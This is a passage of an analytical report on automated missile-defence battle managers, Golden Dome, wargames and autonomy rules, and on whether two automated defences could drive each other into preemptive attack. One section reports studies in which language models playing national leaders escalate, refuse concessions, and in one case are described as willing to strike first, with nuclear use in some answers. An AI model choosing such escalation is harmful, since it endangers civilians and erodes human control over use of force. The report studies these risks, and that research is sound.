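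RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account puts more weight on two other causes: the Americans did not understand a decision made by China's AI system, and attacking unmanned equipment seemed to carry little risk. The second cause is particularly relevant in orbit, where the targets would be uncrewed satellites. In the game, attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft soon led to attacks on people.

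RAND's players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. A government might therefore switch its battle manager to automatic fire as a signal, without expecting to fight. But the game offers little evidence that automated missile defences provoke each other. China did not escalate when the allies made their defences autonomous, and the defences later fired at missiles that really were approaching. It was also a single game, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

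The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used a more controlled design for the 2023 games described in its report *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised an invented country, Green, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, one that received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and one that did not know what those capabilities were. Purple's moves followed a script that became more aggressive in each round, whatever the players did.

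In the first round, a dispute between Purple and Green's ally became a crisis. In the second, Purple launched limited missile strikes on the ally, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both Green and its ally with conventional weapons, hitting Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, how much pressure they applied in the first round or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The players saw the crisis mainly as a contest between human leaders and looked for ways to slow it down. But the group that did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response in the third round. Its players hoped a stronger attack would make up for what they did not know.

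The groups also tended to choose different targets, though this difference was not statistically significant. Players who knew Purple's capabilities preferred to attack its information-processing and decision-support systems, partly to prevent retaliation at machine speed, while players who did not know them preferred to attack its weapons. Against a missile defence, either choice would be defence suppression.

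The sample was too small to rule out other differences between the groups. If CSIS divided the players evenly, the two groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have had to differ by about 50 percentage points for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Members of each group also discussed their choices together, so their answers were not independent. The one significant difference could also be a false positive. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent standard have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

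In the CSIS game, people made every decision for Green and a script controlled Purple, so it tested how people respond to a rival that uses AI, not how two automated systems respond to each other. CSIS takes its results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and writes that leaders are unlikely to hand all their decisions to an algorithm, but a game with this design could not have shown otherwise. Some players worried that Purple's warning software might misread extra surveillance flights as preparations for an attack, but sent the flights anyway because they wanted the information.

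Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of wargames that more directly tested the temptation to disable an opponent's systems. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the players were military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some could exploit a cyber weakness in the rival's nuclear command system, and many of them did. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage chose to launch a nuclear attack. The players had time to talk, so human deliberation does not always prevent a first strike when the opponent looks vulnerable.

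### Language models playing national leaders

Researchers can run far more wargames with language models than with people. In an influential early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies have found that newer ones also escalate.

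In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. Neither could see what the other had chosen until both had decided. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

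Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. Players sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made concessions or withdrew, even under acute pressure. This matters because two frightened but rational governments avoid war by backing down. Payne also describes one model as willing to launch a first strike when it perceived a vulnerability.

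Deadlines changed the results. Excluding games between copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Few games were played, and the deadlines were part of the scenario, not limits on the models' computing time. The results suggest that a model's behaviour in a slow crisis is a poor guide to how it will behave when waiting means losing.

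Payne's design shares some features with a fight between battle managers. Each side must act before seeing the other's move. The game also includes random accidents, which replace a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knows it was an accident, so the opponent has to decide whether it is facing an error or a deliberate attack.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models narrower questions but collected far more answers. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

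In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nuclear threats made up 22 per cent of GLM's answers. Gemini chose to use nuclear force more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it also chose no escalation most often, at 58 per cent.

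A low rate per answer can still add up over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use in each turn would have a 26 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a game of that length. Real decisions would not be independent, and the scenarios in the benchmark differ from turns in a game, so this calculation only illustrates why the two kinds of study can give such different impressions.

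The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although the researchers used a setting that allows some random variation and shuffled the options each time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased how often three models chose nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

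These language-model studies are weak evidence about engagement software. The models read a description of a crisis and play or advise a leader, whereas a battle manager applies its owners' rules to sensor data. Payne's models produced nearly 1,200 words of reasoning for each player in each turn, while a boost-phase defence may have 15 seconds to decide. Language models have also learned from human writing about war, so their choices may partly reflect the stories and theories in it. A conventional battle manager has not learned from such writing, and should respond the same way each time it receives the same data.

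The studies are more relevant to the people around the battle manager. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may shape the assessments and options leaders receive, even if people keep control of nuclear weapons. For example, a model could help a government decide whether a crisis is serious enough to put its missile defence on automatic fire. Advice that changes with the wording of a question would be a poor basis for that decision.

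### How people react to an automated threat

A state might automate its weapons to frighten its rival. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain that involved threats to launch nuclear weapons.

The respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Putin would control the launch. In the other, Russia had announced that a computer would launch automatically if its warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and Western intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

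The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. On average, those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about human control. They were also more reluctant to cross Russia's red line, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to doing so, compared with 11 per cent in the other group. The automated system raised their estimate of the chance of an accidental nuclear launch by about 13 points.

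A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to cross the red line.

The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions. Support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet the politicians put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat at roughly 39 per cent in both versions, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

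In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call these effects meaningful but modest, and acknowledge the inconsistencies. They also point out that a state could bluff about having such a system, since rivals would find it very hard to check. The experiments are some evidence that automation can bring an advantage in a crisis, which could tempt governments to adopt it despite the danger.

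But the advantage depends on facing an opponent who can back down, such as a politician, rather than a battle manager that can only fire or hold fire. The surveys also did not measure support for destroying the automated system before it could launch, which fear of an accident might increase.

Players in the CSIS game responded more aggressively when they did not know how their rival used AI, whereas uncertainty may have made the British politicians more cautious. But the players were already fighting a conventional war, and the politicians could still stay out of one. An automated threat may therefore discourage a rival from entering a conflict but encourage it to strike harder once fighting has begun.

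## How much do today's missile defences decide for themselves?

Defences against short-range threats routinely fire automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. The United States still relies on people to authorise fire against intercontinental missiles, because its interceptors meet the warheads in midcourse, which leaves time for a human decision. Golden Dome would extend automatic fire to interceptors in orbit. As of December 2026, these are still prototypes, and the Pentagon has not published the rules under which they would fire.

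### Automatic modes in service

The last defence of many warships is a gun with its own radar. The US Navy says its version, Phalanx, can search for a missile, track it, fire at it and check the result by itself. Once sailors switch on the automatic mode, the gun shoots at objects whose speed and path match those of an incoming missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's reach of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a sailor has very little time to stop the gun from firing by mistake. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at radar decoys released by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the battleship.

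The Aegis system gives its crew finer control. Scharre explains in *Army of None* that the crew loads "doctrine statements", rules based on features such as a track's speed, altitude and heading. Officers also choose what the software may do when a track meets a rule. In the lower settings, the software prepares the shot and a sailor fires, but in the highest, Auto-Special, it fires by itself unless someone intervenes. The crew can block every launch by turning a physical key, the fire inhibit switch, to the safe position. The captain's most important decisions are therefore which rules to load and when to turn the key, and both come before the engagement.

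Patriot crews choose between a semi-automatic mode, in which a person orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless a person stops it. The automatic mode is mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to react than aircraft do. Headquarters also limits when the crew may fire by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons free" a battery may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The self-defence exception is wide because the software can mistake an aircraft for a missile, as it did with a British Tornado in 2003.

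The software of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, also predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors. Published accounts differ on whether a soldier approves each launch or the crew can only intervene. Israel may use both arrangements, depending on how many rockets are in the air.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend another Israeli system, the one that issues public warnings, as a model for Golden Dome. A radar detection can set off a warning within seconds without human involvement, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The analogy is useful, but a false alarm in the Israeli system sends people to shelters, while one in Golden Dome could launch a weapon. There have also been no intercontinental missile attacks to rehearse against, so the designers of an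 orbiting defence would have to rely on tests and simulations.

In 2015 Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can choose and attack targets under human supervision. None is known to have started a war, which is a fair argument against treating all automatic defence as dangerous. But nearly all of them fire at things already approaching the place they defend, and most have too short a range to hit the other side's defences.

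The range limit does not apply to every interceptor on Aegis ships. In February 2008 the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* used an interceptor designed for missile defence to destroy a failing American satellite. Engineers first had to modify the software, and the defence secretary gave the order. The same hardware can therefore destroy missiles or satellites, and its programming and the need for permission had kept it to missile defence.

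Automated weapons for attacking defences also exist, but not in orbit. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that entered service decades ago, circles over an area until it detects a type of radar stored in its memory, then dives into it. A person decides where and when to launch the Harpy, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. China is among the countries that bought it.

### Where a person still authorises the shot

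The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small number of intercontinental missiles. Software tracks the warheads, predicts where they will land and recommends when to fire and how many interceptors to use. Soldiers in Colorado and Alaska operate the system, and they need authority to launch from a chain of command that runs up to the head of US Northern Command.

People in the chain of command have time to approve the shot, because a warhead from North Korea coasts for 20 to 30 minutes. They can compare reports from different sensors and ask whether the attack makes sense. But most of what they know about the attack comes from the same software that recommends the shot, so their approval is an independent check only to the extent that they have other sources of information.

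### Golden Dome's command system

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. But General Guetlein said on 17 September 2026 that the programme, Golden Dome, would give priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The programme's first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing weapons and sensors. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

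The 2028 system will therefore consist largely of weapons that already have their own modes and firing rules, connected by new software. In January, Guetlein named a baseline command-and-control system and the integration of interceptors into it as top priorities for the next two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. A group of nine companies is guiding the network's development. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the software could also spread to American forces overseas.

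The first two large tests concentrated on this software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, told a conference that they checked the software and links between sensors and weapons that "perhaps are different than what today exists". DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that one took place in June at the White Sands range in New Mexico. Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, said in November that the system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that few details of the tests are available. The Pentagon has not said whether they included a false alarm, a change from human to automatic control, or an opponent whose own forces reacted. Passing data from a radar to a launcher does not show how the system would behave in those conditions.

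Guetlein gave the clearest public account of who would be in control on 14 September, when he described a system with a human fully in the loop in peacetime and more automation as the threat accelerates. This is reassuring about peacetime, when people have time to check and the chance of a real attack is tiny. But it also means that human restraint on the system would be weakest in a crisis, when a false alarm is most likely to look real. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would make the change to more automation, which engagements the system would then refuse, and what would happen if an opponent learned how to trigger the change. Among the programme's public awards, they found no contract for the rule that connects sensor to shooter, the model for rehearsing it or the test to prove it. Such a contract could be secret, so its absence shows only that outsiders cannot judge the rule.

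In a statement to the Senate, Guetlein said that Golden Dome would "expand decision space". The system could give a president more time to decide, since there would be less reason to retaliate before warheads landed if a defence might stop them. But whoever supervises a boost-phase interceptor would have only seconds to question the first shot.

### The search for AI

Missile defences can fire automatically without AI, and Phalanx has done so for decades using simple rules. The Pentagon now wants machine learning as well, mostly to interpret sensor data. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into a current picture of threats from space and missiles. According to the request, which Peck (2026) quotes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile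 threats*, existing tools have difficulty separating objects that are close together.

The new software would produce alerts with a confidence score. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or straight into automated command and control. With the last option, a machine's estimate of a threat could reach other machines before any person had assessed it. The estimate would be misleading if it didn't account for how likely an attack was before the alert. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Its request is not specifically for boost-phase defence, but a five-second delay would use up a third of the 15 seconds that such a defence has against a solid-fuelled missile.

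The Army has described how it might transfer decisions from operators to software. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), it planned to list everything people do at each terminal in a fire-control centre, identify the data behind each action, write a "decision rubric" for using the data, and program AI to follow it. The method is sensible for routine work, but it captures only what operators do often enough for someone to write down. In November 1979, officers rejected a false warning of attack partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, a consideration that would not appear in a list of tasks at a terminal.

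Defense One (2025) reports that officials at a missile defence conference in August 2025 would not explain what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice. But Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He thought this would let people act faster while still overseeing the decision to fire.

### Interceptors and money

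Twelve companies are competing to build Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors, with prototypes due by 2028. All twelve had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the tests covered propulsion and passing sensor data to interceptors, although not every company had to show the same things. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each company must show it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each success earns $126 million, and the first company to succeed gets another $40 million. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes in total, and would buy a full constellation only if the programme's managers judged it feasible.

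Reaching a fixed point is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile, and is closer to what an attack on a satellite would require. A company could therefore pass the next stage without showing that its weapon works as a missile defence.

The programme has money under contract, but new funding is uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For the 2027 financial year the Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion, almost all of it through a special budget bill that Congress may never pass. Senators instead proposed about $9.8 billion through the ordinary defence budget. By late November Congress had passed none of that year's spending bills, and a stopgap measure was keeping the government open until 11 December.

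Holmes said in mid-November that the programme was "not concerned" about the stopgap, because it had committed all its 2026 money to contracts. A week later the White House asked Congress for $5 billion in the next stopgap. It warned that Golden Dome would be "unable to continue production" without the money (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*). Both statements can be true, because contractors can keep spending money they have already won even if the programme has none left for new orders.

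Estimates of the total cost differ because they describe different systems. Guetlein put the programme at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a defence that fully carried out the executive order. The Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings on the actual design, so Congress has no independent estimate for it. If money runs short, the larger command-and-control tests planned for the coming year may be affected first. DefenseScoop reports that they cannot go ahead without 2027 funding.

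### American weapons already in orbit

On the same day as Guetlein's remarks about automation, the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons". No American official had said this publicly before, and Meink refused to add details. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, as suggesting that the weapons might be jammers. Jammers interfere with a satellite's signals without creating debris.

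A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that commanders could use US weapons in space for "offensive and defensive purposes" and would act at the direction of combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (*Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space*, 2026). This suggests that people control the decision to use the weapons, but it does not settle whether a person would approve each attack, because switching on an automatic mode is also a way for a commander to give a direction.

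There is no public evidence that these weapons are connected to Golden Dome or can hit missiles. They matter here because the United States now openly has weapons in orbit that it can use offensively, while also building a missile defence there. An opponent watching an unidentified American satellite may not know which programme it belongs to.

The United States also wants more destructive weapons. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, told a conference in August 2026 that jammers were not enough, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non kinetic weapons for space war* (2026). His priorities for 2029 to 2033 include ways to counter large satellite constellations in low orbit. He did not want American forces to be at risk from a constellation that could "find, fix, track, and target them", and he also called for more machine-to-machine connections in command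 and control (Defense One, 2026). Attacking a constellation that tracked missiles would be defence suppression, but Whiting was describing requirements, not weapons in service.

### Russia

Russia has the only other long-established defence against intercontinental missiles. It protects the Moscow region with a large radar and about 68 short-range interceptors, which outside analysts believe carry nuclear warheads. Because the interceptors have such a short range, the system would have to act very quickly, so its computers presumably handle most of an engagement. It is not publicly known who must authorise the first launch, or whether that authority could pass to the computers.

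Much more is public about Russia's weapons against satellites, because tests are visible, but this information doesn't show how much Russian software could decide for itself. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station. US Space Command reported that a Russian satellite released a fast-moving object in July 2020, and considered this a weapons test. Whiting has also warned of a possible Russian nuclear weapon in orbit, in an account published by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. Placing one there would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

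The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for launching nuclear weapons, called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it using interviews with people who had worked on it, including the retired missile officer Valery Yarynich. Soviet leaders could activate the system in a crisis. It then used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground tremors, and checked whether the leadership could still communicate. If it detected explosions and lost contact with the leaders, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

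Soviet forces tested Perimeter in November 1984 and put it on duty early in 1985. According to Hoffman, its designers considered a version without a crew, but Soviet leaders did not adopt it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Public evidence does not show whether Russia has since changed the crew's role.

By Hoffman's account, people activated Perimeter beforehand and other people made the final launch, so it does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that a state has already let a machine decide on nuclear war. The system also waited for explosions rather than warnings of an attack, so a false alarm caused by the rising moon or a faulty chip could not have triggered it. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on warning, since their forces could retaliate even after their deaths. That gave them more time to decide, whereas a battle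 manager that fires before anything has landed gives them less. Perimeter is better evidence that a nuclear power will automate part of its command system when it fears losing the ability to respond.

### China

China has tested interceptors against ballistic missiles in midcourse since 2010, and in October 2026 it fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile. It is also building the sensors that a battle manager would need. In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese engineers had developed a prototype that combined data from many sensors and could track up to 1,000 missile launches at once. Tracking is half of battle management, and the report did not establish that the software could also assign weapons or fire them.

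American officials describe a similar system for attacking ships. At a nomination hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker said Chinese satellites could follow aircraft carriers from the moment they left port and cue missiles against them. Whiting counts more than 510 Chinese intelligence and surveillance satellites among over 1,300 in operation. Most of the steps from detecting a target to assigning a weapon are the same for a carrier as for a missile, so China evidently has experience with much of the software needed for missile defence. It is unknown how many of those steps need a person's approval.

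In another speech, Whiting said that China and Russia were fielding jammers, cyber weapons, directed-energy weapons, satellites that can inspect others, and anti-satellite weapons. Samson agrees that both have jammers in orbit. Whiting is well placed to know, but was also arguing for larger American space forces. The public evidence is better for anti-satellite weapons, because both countries' tests have left debris that anyone can track, than for jammers and cyber weapons, which leave almost no trace.

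Neither Russia nor China has published anything like Guetlein's account of how control might move from people to software in a crisis. Their systems could be extensively automated, or they could be under strict human control that neither country sees any advantage in advertising. The scenario of two opposing automatic battle managers therefore relies on published plans for the American side and on inference from hardware for the Russian or Chinese side.

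### The rules in force

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what level is appropriate. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this for urgent military need.

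The directive exempts some supervised defences from that review, including those that protect a base or a crewed ship from sudden or very large attacks. Phalanx fits this description. A constellation protecting a continent does not obviously fit it, so Golden Dome's interceptors would probably need the review if software could select their targets. The directive also defines a supervised weapon as one that lets people stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon whose supervisor has 15 seconds and little independent information might meet that definition without the supervision providing much protection. There is no public record of how officials have applied either test to Golden Dome.

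Some nuclear powers have made firmer promises about human control, but only over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves in 2022 to keeping people in control of those decisions, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over them. Russia has made no comparable public commitment. These promises do not cover firing an ordinary interceptor or attacking a satellite, even if either might lead to nuclear war. But firing one of Moscow's interceptors with a nuclear warhead would be both missile defence and a use of nuclear weapons.

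The American promise of 2022 covered actions "critical to informing" the president's launch decision as well as those that carry it out. If Golden Dome's software helped to warn a president of an attack, the promise would arguably require a person in the loop for that warning, but not for firing an interceptor.

International law places few limits on conventional interceptors in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there, but not weapons that destroy by collision. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned American and Soviet missile defences in space until the United States withdrew in 2002. The United States has also pledged not to carry out anti-satellite tests that create debris, but the pledge does not cover use in war.

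| Rule | Automatic fire at a missile | Automatic attack on a satellite | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed, usually after review | Allowed, usually after review | Separate nuclear policy requires a person |
| Nuclear human-control promises | No limit on conventional interceptors | No limit on conventional weapons | A person must decide |
| Outer Space Treaty | No limit on conventional interceptors | No specific ban on conventional weapons | No nuclear weapons stationed in orbit |

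On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

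How the text defines an autonomous weapon will determine whether it covers missile defence. A definition based on selecting and attacking targets without human intervention would include the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, and governments that own such systems would want an exception for them. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, limited, among other conditions, to lethal weapons that people cannot stop once the weapons have started. Under that wording, the rules would not cover a battle manager that people could switch off, even if they had no time to do so.

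## Which real deployments could produce a preemptive exchange?

No two states yet have automated defences that could attack each other. For their battle managers to drive each other into attacking first, five conditions would have to hold together:

- Both sides let software fire without human approval.
- The software on both sides may attack the other's defence, as well as missiles in flight.
- Attacking first brings a better result than being attacked first.
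- Each side's sensors detect what the other's system does, and its software responds.
- The exchange moves too fast for a person to stop it.

Fear of losing its missile defence within minutes can bring about several of the five conditions at once, because it gives a government reason to automate the defence, let it strike early and watch the other side closely. The conditions are therefore not independent, and the chance that all five hold in some future crisis is probably higher than the 3 per cent or so that would follow if they were independent and each had an even chance.

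The table compares three deployments as they stood in December 2026.

| Condition | Two orbiting defences | Ships and air defences at close range | Homeland defences linked to nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides automated | No, neither is in service | Yes, when crews select automatic modes | Mostly for tracking and advice |
| Software may attack the other's defence | Unknown | Only anti-radar weapons that people have launched | No known case |
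| Gain from going first | Yes, if platforms carry several interceptors | Probably | Small while submarines can survive |
| Each side reacts to the other | Depends on the rules loaded | Yes, within seconds | Yes, within minutes or hours |
| Too fast to stop | At short distances | In the last minute or so of a missile's flight | No |

### Two orbiting defences

Two orbiting defences would fit the scenario best, but neither exists. The American interceptors are still prototypes, and China is not known to have put a constellation of interceptors into orbit. The condition that both sides be automated is therefore not met today. It would be met if both countries put large constellations into service and set them to fire automatically at rising missiles, as boost-phase interception practically requires.

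The software would also need permission to attack satellites. An owner could grant it openly, with a rule that treats an armed satellite as a threat, or without intending preemption. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that some automatic defences already aim at the source of incoming fire, which makes defence harder to distinguish from offence.

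Suppose an American satellite with ten interceptors fires one at a false alarm, and the interceptor's path takes it close to a Chinese satellite. If the Chinese software may fire only at the approaching interceptor, each side uses up one weapon and the incident can end there. If it may also fire at the satellite that launched the interceptor, it could destroy the nine still on board. The American software would then be responding to a real attack, so a rule written for self-defence could turn one mistaken shot into a fight between the two defences.

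Interceptors are fast, but they can still leave time for human control. At 6 kilometres a second, an interceptor takes nearly three minutes to reach a platform 1,000 kilometres away, though only 17 seconds to reach one 100 kilometres away. A rising missile is out of reach within minutes, which is a reason to automate shots at missiles. That reason doesn't apply to satellites in low orbit, which come round again about every 90 minutes. An owner would automate shots at satellites mainly for fear that its own defence would be destroyed first. An owner that expected most of its platforms to survive the opening salvo could keep a person in charge of those shots.

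### Ships and air defences at close range

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the ships and air defences around it already meet most of the conditions. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries have automatic modes, and Chinese warships carry guns much like Phalanx. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the water until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and one at 1,000 metres a second takes 28 seconds.

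As in orbit, striking first probably gives an advantage because each missile fired could destroy more than one of the enemy's. An American destroyer has at least 90 launch tubes. If 20 anti-ship missiles were enough to overwhelm its defences and sink it (an illustrative figure), each would destroy four or five of the ship's missiles on average.

Deployed missile defences do not meet the condition that they be permitted to attack without a human order. Their automatic modes fire at approaching objects, but a person has to order a strike on the ship or battery that launched them. Anti-radar drones such as Israel's Harpy are an exception, because they find their own targets once launched.

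Such drones could start a chain of attacks using only existing weapons. Suppose that in a crisis each side keeps anti-radar drones circling near the other's forces. One side's battery switches on its radar to examine an unidentified aircraft, and a drone dives at the radar. The battery, in automatic mode, fires at the drone. The other side switches on more radars to find out where the battery's missile is going, and more drones dive at those radars. People would have launched the drones and selected the automatic modes, but nobody would have approved the individual attacks. The chain is hypothetical because no state is known to keep such drones on standing patrol near a rival's defences.

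Altmann and Sauer describe a more advanced version, in which swarms of armed drones face each other at close range during a crisis. The drones' software would have a split second to dodge or counter-attack, and it might mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket flame or a sudden manoeuvre for the start of an attack. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer thought weapons with this kind of autonomy could arrive very soon. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that war between swarms of thousands of drones might be several decades away.

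A similar sequence has already happened at human speed. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, on 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded by attacking Syria's air defences. Russia eventually stepped in and calmed the situation. Two automated systems might repeat these steps before any third country could intervene.

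According to the essay, uncrewed weapons encourage this kind of risk-taking, since Iran would probably not have sent a crewed aircraft. But in wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which the essay also cites, players retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for that of a crewed aircraft. Both could be true if uncrewed weapons make provocations more common and each response milder.

But the milder response depends on a person's judgement. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump ordered a strike in return. He cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because it seemed disproportionate, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. An automated battle manager would choose a milder response only if someone had written that into its rules.

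### Homeland defences and nuclear forces

Homeland defences linked to nuclear forces could lead to the worst outcome, but they are furthest from meeting the conditions. They most clearly fail the permission condition, because no state is known to let software order a nuclear strike. Leaders would also have some minutes to decide while an intercontinental missile is in flight.

Striking first gains little if enough of the victim's weapons would survive. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) examines whether AI could help an attacker find and destroy those weapons. To disarm a fleet of missile submarines, the attacker would have to detect, identify, follow and hit every one of them at almost the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited power and poor communications. Missiles on trucks are also difficult targets, because a truck that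 has been found can move before a weapon arrives. A single surviving warhead could destroy a city, so even a small chance of failure might deter an attacker.

But a government may wrongly believe that its forces are vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are more likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. A rival's orbiting defence could cause this fear if it seemed able to stop the few missiles that would survive a first strike. A frightened government might raise its alert level, let field commanders fire without further orders or automate more of its launch process. The missing condition would hold if the government let software launch on warning.

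A conventional fight could also affect nuclear forces through shared equipment. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that some command systems carry both conventional and nuclear orders. An attack meant only to disrupt conventional forces could therefore threaten a state's control of its nuclear weapons.

### The flash war argument

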